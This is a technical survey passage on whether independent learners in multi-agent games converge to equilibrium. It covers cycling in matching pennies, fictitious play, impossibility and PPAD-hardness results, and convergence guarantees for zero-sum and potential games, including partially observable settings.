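Another agent's policy determines both what that agent will do next and what its past actions reveal about hidden information. The second effect disappears if every agent sees the full state. Otherwise, when the other agent changes its policy, the same observation can imply something different about what is hidden, so the learner may need to respond to it differently.

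A small poker game isolates this effect. The pot holds 1. Player 1 has a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and player 2's hand beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. Player 1 can bet 1 or show the cards without betting (check). If player 1 bets, player 2 can match the bet (call) or give up the pot (fold). Player 1 always bets with a strong hand and bets with a weak hand (bluffs) with probability $\beta$.

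Calling a weak hand wins 2, the pot and the bet, and calling a strong hand loses 1. Folding is worth 0. A bet comes from a strong hand with probability $\tfrac12$ and from a weak one with probability $\tfrac12\beta$, so the value of calling is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times (-1) + \tfrac12\beta \times 2}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\beta} = \frac{2\beta - 1}{1 + \beta}.$$

| How often weak hands bluff | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Value of calling |
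|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | −1 |
| half the time | 1/3 | 0 |
| always | 1/2 | +0.5 |

Player 1 makes no decisions after betting, so player 2 has no future behaviour to predict. The result of calling against each hand is also the same in every row. Only player 2's belief about the hidden hand changes, and this turns calling from a clear mistake into a clear gain. Player 2 cannot anticipate the change, because its history when it decides is always "player 1 bet".

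*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for an action's value at a given history. The value is an average over all the hidden situations consistent with that history, each weighted by the probability that chance and the other players would make the moves that lead to it. The agent's own past action probabilities cancel out if it remembers everything it saw and did. If its memory is shorter, they no longer cancel, and its own learning can also change what an observation means.

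At the equilibrium of this game, player 1 bluffs with weak hands half the time and player 2 calls half the time. If player 1 bluffs more than that, player 2 gains by calling more. Once player 2 calls more than half the time, player 1 gains by bluffing less, which makes calling a mistake. The players' strategies therefore circle the equilibrium. Whether they reach it depends on how the players update them, and matching pennies shows this with the least algebra.

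### Matching pennies, step by step

Let $x = p - \tfrac12$ and $y = q - \tfrac12$ be the differences between each player's probability of playing heads and one half. Player 1's expected return is $J = 4xy$, the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, and exploitability is $|x| + |y|$.

Each player follows the slope of its own return. Player 1's return rises with $x$ at a rate of $4y$. Player 2 earns $-J$, which rises with $y$ at a rate of $-4x$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new values are

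$$x' = x + 4\eta y, \qquad y' = y - 4\eta x.$$

Squaring and adding these makes the mixed terms $8\eta xy$ and $-8\eta xy$ cancel, leaving

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.04. Starting from $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 32 steps, and their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.87 each time. After about 85 steps, one of them reaches a probability of 0 or 1. This happens without sampling noise or a neural network. Both players know their slopes exactly, and each moves in the direction that would help it if the other player's strategy stayed fixed.

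The factor $1 + 16\eta^2$ is greater than 1 for any step size, so no schedule of step sizes brings the players closer to equilibrium than they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and steps that shrink fast enough keep the total growth finite, but the distance to equilibrium still never decreases. The shrinking steps that make Q-learning converge for one agent therefore do not bring these players to equilibrium.

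In the limit of infinitely small steps, $x$ changes at a rate of $4y$ and $y$ at a rate of $-4x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at a rate of $8xy - 8xy = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium. With steps of finite size they spiral outward, because each step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. The poker game follows the same equations with a 1 in place of each 4, if $x$ and $y$ stand for how far the calling and bluffing probabilities are from one half.

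Taking turns gives a third pattern. If player 2 computes its step after seeing player 1's new policy, its update becomes $y' = y - 4\eta x'$, and the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + 4\eta xy$ stays constant, which confines the path to an ellipse. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a starting distance of 0.1, the distance stays between about 0.095 and 0.105 forever. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved more generally that in two-player zero-sum games whose payoff is linear in each player's strategy, alternating steps below a certain size keep play bounded, and almost every starting point has a path that returns arbitrarily close to it. Their proof allows strategies to be any real numbers, so it does not cover probabilities that reach 0 or 1.

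### The average policy can converge when the last one does not

When the players' policies move around a closed circle, each player favours heads for as long as it favours tails, so its average probability of heads over a full cycle is exactly one half. The average of all policies held during training can therefore be an equilibrium even if no single policy is close to an equilibrium.

The usual proof of this relies on regret, the additional reward that a player would have earned over the whole of training by using the best single fixed policy in hindsight. For two-player zero-sum games, rearranging the definition of exploitability gives

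$$\mathrm{expl}(\text{average policy after } T \text{ rounds}) = \frac{\mathrm{Regret}_1 + \mathrm{Regret}_2}{2T}.$$

If both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the average policy approaches equilibrium. The equation does not bound the exploitability of the last iterate, which is the policy at the end of training.

In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) analysed the outward spiral when probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. They studied a version of gradient descent in which each player adds up its past payoffs and picks the nearest valid policy. In any two-action zero-sum game with a single equilibrium in which both players randomise, play reaches the boundary after finitely many steps and stays there, so at every later step at least one player chooses an action with certainty. In matching pennies, the last iterate's exploitability is then always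 at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. Yet regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, because each trip around the boundary adds a limited amount and takes longer than the one before. The average policy's exploitability therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Without the boundary, the spiral could grow without limit and the average would not converge.

Using the average policy is harder than proving that it works. In a game with several moves, the correct average is a mixture in which the player draws one of its past policies before the game and follows it to the end. Averaging action probabilities separately at each history gives a different result. Suppose half of a player's past policies enter a room and then play heads, while the other half never enter but would play tails if they did. The mixture always plays heads in the room, but the separate average plays tails half the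 time. To match the mixture, the separate average has to weight each policy by how likely it was to reach the room.

With neural networks, the player must either store many copies or train another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' parameters, as Straka and colleagues did for Generals.io, takes much less memory or computation but generally yields a different policy. Perolat and colleagues cite the difficulty of averaging networks as a reason to look for methods whose last iterate converges. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that "optimistic" variants of the standard learning rules, which adjust each step using a prediction of the next payoff, can achieve last-iterate convergence.

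### Cycling and chaos in larger zero-sum games

The cycling in matching pennies is typical of a large family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far and plays the policy that maximises this total minus a penalty for being too predictable. The family includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its total past payoff. The penalty stays the same size as payoffs accumulate, unlike a regularisation term applied at every step, which can stop the cycling but shifts the equilibrium.

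*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that these rules are recurrent in two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

The proof has two steps, both about the players' running payoff totals. First, a set of starting points keeps its volume as learning proceeds, so it can never shrink to a point. The volume is preserved because an action's payoff depends on the opponent's policy and not on the player's own. Second, a measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant, as the radius does in matching pennies, which keeps the differences between the totals bounded. Recurrence then follows from a theorem that Henri Poincaré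 proved in 1890.

The theorem assumes continuous time and players who learn what every action would have earned. If no equilibrium uses all the actions, players stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep shifting among the rest. Play can settle only if the game's only equilibrium is deterministic. Hidden information does not remove the cycles. Perolat and colleagues extended the recurrence result to games with several moves and hidden information, again assuming continuous time, along with exact values and an equilibrium that uses every action.

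With steps of finite size, play can become unpredictable as well as unstable. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that under multiplicative weights with a small constant step size $\varepsilon$, a cloud of starting points, again measured in payoff totals, grows exponentially in volume. Two runs that begin almost identically can therefore end up far apart, and the time for a tiny gap to double is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The spiral in matching pennies gives a feel for the rate. Each step multiplies both the area of a cloud and the squared gap between two runs by 1.04, so a gap doubles in about 35 steps.

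The result covers all two-player zero-sum games except trivial ones in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. It holds only while every action keeps at least some minimum probability, and learning tends to push some probabilities towards zero, which breaks this condition. It also concerns the successive policies rather than their average, which still approaches equilibrium to within an error that depends on the step size.

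### Outside zero-sum games, the average can fail too

If the players' interests are not strictly opposed, low regret guarantees only that average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This guarantee is weak because, according to a result cited by Mertikopoulos and colleagues, such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

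Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is the classic example of a learning process whose averages may never settle. Each player assumes that its opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, estimates that distribution from the frequencies of past actions, and plays a best response to it. This is the simplest form of the independent learner's assumption that its environment is stationary. According to a review by Ozdaglar and colleagues, the estimated frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game and in every game with identical rewards, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they can fail to converge in other games.

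One version of Shapley's example is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each sign a third of the time. Under fictitious play, each player picks the sign that beats the opponent's most frequent sign so far. Suppose player 1 is playing rock and player 2 is playing paper. Paper eventually becomes player 2's most frequent sign, so player 1 switches to scissors. Scissors then becomes player 1's most frequent sign, so player 2 switches to rock, and play continues this way through all six combinations that have a winner.

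Each spell has to outweigh a longer history than the one before, so it lasts about 1.47 times as long. The latest spell therefore always makes up about a third of all play so far, which is enough to keep the frequencies changing forever. The players avoid ties, so together they earn 1 per round, more than the average of 2/3 at equilibrium. However, fictitious play requires each player to know its own payoffs and see the other's actions, which learners in a POSG usually cannot do.

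Policy gradient methods can also fail by moving away from an equilibrium they have almost reached. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which several players steer one system, such as a vehicle with several controllers. The state changes linearly with the players' inputs, each input is a linear function of the state, and each player's cost is quadratic in the state and in its own input. If the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces a standard control problem that policy gradient is known to solve. Mazumdar and colleagues also proved that the joint updates come to rest only at Nash equilibria.

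An equilibrium can be a saddle point, which attracts the joint policy from some directions and repels it in others. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ to reduce the cost $\tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy$, and player 2 chooses $y$ to reduce $\tfrac12 y^2 + 2xy$. The point $x = y = 0$ is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone. At $x = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, the slope of player 1's cost in $x$ is $x + 2y = -0.1$, so player 1 increases $x$. The slope of player 2's cost in $y$ is $y + 2x = 0.1$, so player 2 decreases $y$. Both move further from the equilibrium, however small their steps.

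Mazumdar and colleagues proved that if an equilibrium is a saddle point, players who start at random points near it will almost surely not converge to it. They sampled 1,000 two-player games with a two-dimensional state for each setting of the cost and control parameters. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had such an equilibrium. In two of these games, they started both players close to the equilibrium and ran policy gradient. The players moved away and settled into a cycle, and their average policies did not match the equilibrium.

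These players observed the full state, updated simultaneously and used exact gradients, so neither hidden information nor noise explains the failure. However, the counterexamples depend on the players' interests being partly compatible. In the zero-sum version, an equilibrium cannot be a saddle point of this kind, and simultaneous policy gradient always converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence from more distant starting points for a method in which one player leads and the other responds.

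Matching pennies is also zero-sum, but its players spiral outwards. In the control games, a player's payoff falls ever more steeply as it moves away from its best response, and this curvature damps the rotation. A player's payoff in matching pennies is linear in its own probability of playing heads, so it has no curvature to damp the rotation.

### Fluctuations are not always non-stationarity

In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) tested whether two learners fail to settle in practice because of their effect on each other. In BB84, two parties exchange an encryption key using quantum signals, and anyone who intercepts the signals causes errors that the parties can detect. Bagunu trained an eavesdropper and a detector in turn for 20 rounds, using three versions of tabular Q-learning and three levels of background noise.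 After each round, Bagunu trained a new eavesdropper to measure how exploitable the detector was. The detector's exploitability kept swinging, with no sign of settling.

Bagunu then repeatedly retrained each player against a frozen opponent, and the swings were about as large. Much of the movement therefore came from the randomness of training, which gives a different policy each time even in an unchanged environment. At the middle noise level, exploitability fell after a rise more often than chance would explain, as expected if the players were also adapting to each other's changes. At the lowest noise level, Bagunu could not distinguish the swings from training noise.

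## Which convergence guarantees are impossible, and which have been proved?

The cycles in the earlier examples come from particular learning rules, but several theorems limit how much changing the rule can help. Some show that no rule in a broad family converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Others show that reaching an equilibrium can take more computation than any practical learner could do. Proven convergence guarantees mostly cover two-player zero-sum games and games in which the players' interests are aligned.

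### Learners that do not know each other's payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. They proved that this restriction prevents any rule in a broad class from converging to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Independent reinforcement learners are uncoupled, and they usually have less information than the definition allows.

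One version of the proof uses three players in a ring. Each has two actions, A and B, and wants to mismatch the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for playing A against B, 1 for playing B against A, and 0 for a match. At equilibrium, player 1 must leave player 3 indifferent between its actions, so player 1 plays A with probability $a_3/(1 + a_3)$, which depends on player 3's payoffs and not on player 1's own. If every $a_i$ is 1, all three players choose A half the time. If $a_3$ alone rises to 1.5, player 1 chooses A 60 per cent of the time and the others do not change.

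Suppose an uncoupled rule converges in all these games. When $a_3 = 1.5$, the equilibrium is $(0.6, 0.5, 0.5)$, so player 1 must not move from that point. Player 1's rule cannot depend on $a_3$, so player 1 must also not move from there when $a_3 = 1$ and the equilibrium is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The same holds for any player 1 probability near 0.5, so if player 1 alone moves slightly away from equilibrium, its rule does not bring it back. The same is true of players 2 and 3. The Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each player's speed responds to small changes in each probability, therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. At a stable equilibrium, the eigenvalues would all have negative real parts, so their sum would be negative.

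The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend smoothly on the current strategies alone. It also does not rule out convergence guarantees for special families of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, each player's payoffs determine the other's, so a rule that uses only a player's own payoffs still takes the opponent's into account indirectly.

Randomness and memory also make convergence possible, but it can be slow. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a deterministic equilibrium whenever one exists. A player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response, and otherwise picks at random. The search is blind. If ten players with two actions each are all picking at random, the chance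 that they hit a given equilibrium twice in a row is $1/4^{10}$, about one in a million.

*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with $n$ players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs, in the worst case, a number of rounds exponential in $n$ to get within a certain fixed distance of equilibrium. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that a deterministic gradient rule with suitable extra internal variables, which act as memory, can stabilise any given equilibrium in which players randomise, but for every such rule there is another game in which the rule is unstable.

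### Players who know every payoff can fail too

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the condition that players know only their own payoffs. They considered deterministic, memoryless rules that continuously map the current joint strategy to the next one, and found games in which every such rule fails.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives the full proof, which uses a two-player game with three actions each. The game's Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of joint strategies, and that space has no holes. If play flowed from every starting point onto the loop and settled there, the flow would gradually squeeze a solid region onto a ring. This is topologically impossible, just as a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its own rim without tearing. So either some starting points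 never lead to the loop, or arbitrarily small disturbances can carry play away from it and back again.

Such loops are rare. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges in these games. The rule computes an equilibrium in advance and then moves directly toward it, so the difficulty shifts from learning to computing the equilibrium.

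They also extended the theorem to approximate equilibria. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it holds for errors of up to about 0.09, and the games it applies to are no longer vanishingly rare. But the extended theorem only excludes rules under which play can keep returning to every approximate equilibrium and to nothing else. It doesn't exclude a rule that always ends at one good equilibrium, which would solve the game for most purposes.

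### Equilibria that are hard to compute

A learner is an algorithm, so if copies of it converged quickly to an equilibrium in every game, simulating them would be a fast way to compute one. Any proof that equilibria are hard to compute therefore also shows that no learner can converge quickly in every game.

The usual proofs rest on a class of problems called PPAD. A typical one involves a directed graph too large to write down, in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Two small circuits compute any node's predecessor and successor. Given a node where one path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist because the path has to end somewhere. But the path can be exponentially long, and nobody knows a method of finding such a node that is always fast. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is as hard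 as any problem in PPAD. Most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for problems this hard, an assumption written $\mathrm{P} \neq \mathrm{PPAD}$.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute with linear programming when players move only once. In games with many steps, the difficulty depends on what information a policy can use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and not on the time, which is all a single agent in an MDP needs. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns and see the full state. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard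 to find.

Even constant accuracy is hard to reach if no player may gain by deviating, whichever state play starts from. If this condition applies only to the game's starting distribution, the proof of hardness at constant accuracy also relies on an unproved conjecture, "PCP for PPAD".

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete even without turn-taking, when one player controls every transition and both players affect the rewards. This holds even if each player has only two actions. The proof arranges the players' incentives so that any solution also solves a hard circuit problem, however strongly the players' actions are correlated.

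The difficulty goes away if policies can depend on the time step. An algorithm can then solve the last step first, use the resulting values as payoffs for the step before, and work backwards. Agents in a POSG can count steps from their histories, so hardness for stationary policies does not by itself rule out their success.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, closed much of this gap. They asked whether all players could run the same efficient algorithm independently and each end up with low regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Every player sees the full state. They proved three negative results:

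- With two players whose policies depend only on the state and the step, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this if $\mathrm{P} \neq \mathrm{PPAD}$.
- With three players whose policies can depend on the whole history, none does under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.
- If the game is unknown and has $m$ players, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in $m$, whatever its computing power. This result needs no unproved assumption.

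All three also cover a central program that controls every player, as long as the players randomise separately within each episode.

The proof shows how a fast learner could be used to compute Nash equilibria quickly. It starts with a two-player game with one move each, whose Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and builds a Markov game in which the players repeat it many times per episode and see each other's moves. If learners achieve low regret after $T$ episodes, drawing one of their $T$ joint policies at random gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Because there are only $T$ candidates, a player who wanted to deviate could watch its opponent's moves, work out which policies are likely to be in use, and predict the next move.

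The total prediction error over an episode, measured on a logarithmic scale, is at most $\ln T$ for $T$ policies, or about 13.8 for a million policies. If the players repeat the game 1,000 times, the predicted probabilities are off by at most about 0.08 per move on average. The deviating player could then play a best response to these nearly correct predictions. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, this deviation gains the player almost nothing, so the players' strategies must already be close to best responses to each other in most repetitions. Their play therefore contains an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, which an algorithm can extract.

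In shared-reward games, the goal is usually to find the best joint policy, not just any equilibrium. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that solving a decentralised POMDP with two agents and a limited number of steps is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but take at most exponential time to check. Some of these problems provably need more than polynomial time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any of them, so this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

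The proof uses the problem of tiling a board with exponentially many squares so that neighbouring tiles fit together. The environment gives each agent the coordinates of one square, and each agent names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. The agents must name the same tile if their squares are the same, and tiles that fit together if their squares are neighbours. They can be certain of success only if they agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole board.

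Garrido-Merchán describes how to rewrite a decentralised POMDP exactly as a single-agent MDP, but the MDP's states are probability distributions over hidden states and all agents' histories. The conversion also requires knowing the transition and observation probabilities, so planners can use it but learners can't use it directly.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no algorithm is fast on every game, but a given benchmark may still be easy.

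### Do the 2026 algorithms weaken the hardness results?

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many hardness results in computer science. Under ETH, 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three terms can be true, takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps to solve with $n$ variables, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which refutes ETH, but the running time is still nearly exponential.

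This doesn't affect $\mathrm{P} \neq \mathrm{PPAD}$, because the new algorithms are nowhere near polynomial. The theorems of Hart and Mas-Colell and the NEXP result use no such assumption. But one recent hardness result does assume a relative of ETH, called "ETH for PPAD". In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) used it to prove that independent learners cannot reach a sufficiently accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, even in games where later rewards count less. Such discounting makes learning easier, because only a limited number of steps matter much. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, about 46 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

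Under that assumption, the path-following problem above takes roughly exponential time in the size $n$ of the two circuits. A solution is easy to check, so one can translate the problem into 3SAT with about $n$ variables and run the new algorithms on it. They refute any version of the assumption that requires a full $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. The version in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) requires only $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. The speed-up is smaller than such a factor, so it does not refute this version. This version still rules out polynomial-time algorithms for approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, so the result of Yorulmaz and colleagues should still hold.

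### What learning without regret does give

Low regret is easy to achieve when players move once per round and then learn what every action would have earned. With $K$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights keeps a player's regret over $T$ rounds below $\sqrt{T \ln K / 2}$ against any opponents. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 74, or 0.0074 per round.

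Suppose every player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per round. If everyone plays their policies from the same randomly chosen past round, the result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, because no player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ on average by committing to one fixed policy. In two-player zero-sum games, each player's average policy is also close to its part of a Nash equilibrium, by the earlier formula for exploitability.

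Uncoupled learners can reach correlated equilibria because coordination is part of that solution concept. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this does not contradict their theorem, which concerns Nash equilibrium, where no coordination is built in.

This guarantee applies to the mixture of all past joint policies, not to the final network from a self-play run. The most recent joint policies can be far from equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

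Saving old copies of each network does not fully solve the problem when the game isn't zero-sum, because the agents must all draw copies from the same training round. In the letter game, two agents earn 10 if they choose the same letter. If both played A for half of training and B for the other half, they always match and earn 10 when they draw copies from the same round, but match only half the time and earn 5 on average when each draws independently.

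One can treat a POSG as a game with a single move, in which each "action" is a policy, or a complete plan for every history. If an agent gets one of two observations at each of five steps and has two actions, its plan must cover 62 observation sequences, so there are $2^{62}$ possible plans, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. The regret limit above grows only with the logarithm of this number, but multiplicative weights would have to store a weight for every plan. Neither Q-learning nor PPO with neural networks has been proved to have low regret over all these plans.

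### Zero-sum games in which everyone sees the state

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich's *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closest to a guarantee for ordinary policy gradient self-play. Two players in a zero-sum stochastic game each observe the state, their own actions and their own rewards. Both run policy gradient with some forced exploration, but one takes much smaller steps than the other. After a polynomial number of episodes, the policy of the player taking smaller steps has low exploitability on average over training.

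The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its return against a worst-case opponent. With enough exploration, any policy that small changes cannot improve is nearly optimal against such an opponent, so policy gradient does not get stuck at a poor policy here, as it can on some other problems.

In matching pennies, suppose player 2's steps are 100 times as large as player 1's, and both are small. Player 2's probability of heads keeps swinging between 0 and 1. Player 1's settles into a smaller cycle, between about 0.45 and 0.55, so even a perfect opponent can win at most about 0.1 per game against player 1. The guarantee covers only the slow player, so getting good policies for both requires a second run with the speeds reversed.

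Ozdaglar and colleagues also review an extension of fictitious play to stochastic games. Each player estimates how its opponent acts in each state and the long-run value of each joint action, then plays a best response to these estimates. In each state, the players are therefore playing a one-move game in which each player's payoffs are its own value estimates. These payoffs change as the players learn, and the two players' estimates need not sum to zero, so the classical theorem for fictitious play does not apply directly. The method addresses this by updating the value estimates much more slowly than the estimates of the opponent's behaviour. The one-move games then stay nearly fixed for long enough for play to settle, and the estimates converge to an equilibrium if the players keep visiting every state.

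*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that two independent learners can converge to equilibrium in a fully observed zero-sum game without seeing each other's actions, a guarantee that standard independent Q-learning lacks. Each player learns from its own rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning, but with two changes. It chooses actions with probabilities that depend smoothly on their estimated values, instead of defaulting to the highest-valued one, and it keeps a separate estimate of each state's value, which it updates more slowly.

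### V-learning and its output

V-learning also applies to general-sum games. Each agent keeps one value estimate per state and step and uses a no-regret rule there to choose its own action, so it needs no table of joint actions. According to the comparison in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), the number of samples V-learning needs in a two-player zero-sum game grows with $A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to each player. For most algorithms that estimate values for joint actions, it grows with at least $AB$. With 100 actions each, $A + B$ is 200 and $AB$ is 10,000. However, the number of samples V-learning needs grows faster with the length of the game.

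The agents learn independently, and their output is a mixture of the policies they used during training, not their final policy. To play it, they draw a past visit to the current state at random and follow the policy they used on that visit. They repeat this at each later step, using only visits from before the one they last drew. In general-sum games, all agents must draw the same visit, so they need a shared source of random numbers. The output is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and in two-player zero-sum games the players' separate parts of it form a Nash equilibrium. The agents must also store their learning history, so memory use grows throughout training.

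Foster and colleagues show that V-learning needs this last stage. The policies that the agents play during training depend only on the state and the step, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues' first theorem therefore implies that these policies cannot give every agent low regret in every game unless $\mathrm{P} = \mathrm{PPAD}$.

Yorulmaz and colleagues avoid shared randomness during training, but their algorithm learns more slowly. Each player runs a modified no-regret rule on its own data. In a game of $H$ steps, the average of the joint policies played over $T$ episodes approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error proportional to $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when $H = 1$, but about 1,300 times as many when $H = 10$. In discounted games, where the number of steps that matter grows only slowly with the accuracy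 required, the total learning time is quasi-polynomial (more than polynomial but far less than exponential). These bounds assume that each player learns the exact value of all its actions after every episode. A version that uses only the player's own experience requires that play can reach every state often enough.

### Games with a common potential

Plain policy gradient has its clearest guarantee in Markov potential games. In these games a single function $\Phi$ tracks every player's incentives. If two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in player $i$'s part, then

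$$U_i(\pi') - U_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi).$$

Every shared-reward game qualifies, with the common return as $\Phi$. Some games in which players have different rewards also qualify, such as certain models of electricity users who respond to prices.

The definition implies that the slope of player $i$'s return with respect to its own policy equals the slope of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. When all players follow their own slopes at once, they therefore climb $\Phi$, even though none of them has access to it. With small enough steps, $\Phi$ rises at every update, and because it is bounded above, the updates must become small. As in the zero-sum case, if no small change to a player's policy would improve its return, that policy is already a best response, so the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues gave a proof along these lines in 2021.

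In the letter game, suppose agent 1 plays A with probability 0.9 and agent 2 with probability 0.2. They match 26 per cent of the time and earn 2.6 on average. The slope of the average return is −6 with respect to agent 1's probability and 8 with respect to agent 2's. With a step size of 0.01, the new probabilities are 0.84 and 0.28, and the average return rises to 3.5. Further steps lead both agents to play A every time. Like the two-speed result, the theorem bounds the average distance from equilibrium over training, so it guarantees that some policy during training is close to equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. It also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium gives the players high returns.

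### Adding hidden information

All the positive results described so far assume that players see the full state. Two papers from 2026 extend the results for potential games to partial observability, each under strong restrictions.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* assumes that each player has its own hidden state, which only its own actions affect, and that the players influence one another only through their rewards. Several transmitters sharing a radio channel are one example. The players don't communicate.

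The paper assumes that when two histories lead to different beliefs about the hidden state, each further action and observation shrinks the difference to at most $1 - \rho$ times its previous size. A player can then base its policy on only its last $m$ observations and the actions between them. In a game of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring the earlier history changes any player's return by at most $4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$.

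With $H = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, for example, a memory of five observations gives an error of at most 0.04, compared with a maximum return of 10. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations, the player has 512 possible memories, compared with 524,288 possible full histories by the last step.

Each player repeatedly collects episodes with its current policy, estimates the value of each action for each memory, and moves its policy slightly towards the best actions. The small updates keep the players' policies from cycling. At some point during training, the joint policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the full POSG, even against deviations that use the whole history. The algorithm's complexity is quasi-polynomial and does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

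The guarantee is far from practical. With the five-observation memory above, a target accuracy of 0.1, and a probability of at least 0.1 for every observation in every state, the proof requires more than $10^{25}$ episodes per policy update, though real problems may need far fewer. The theorem also assumes that the policies visited in training reach the situations that matter for best responses.

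*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) does not require separate hidden states, but its agents share some of their observations and actions through a common memory. Each agent compresses both the shared information and its own, for example by keeping only recent observations. All agents then run natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. The largest gain any agent could get by deviating, averaged over $T$ updates, is at most a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a fixed error from the information lost in compression. The proof assumes that agents know the exact advantage of each action, which they would have to estimate in practice.

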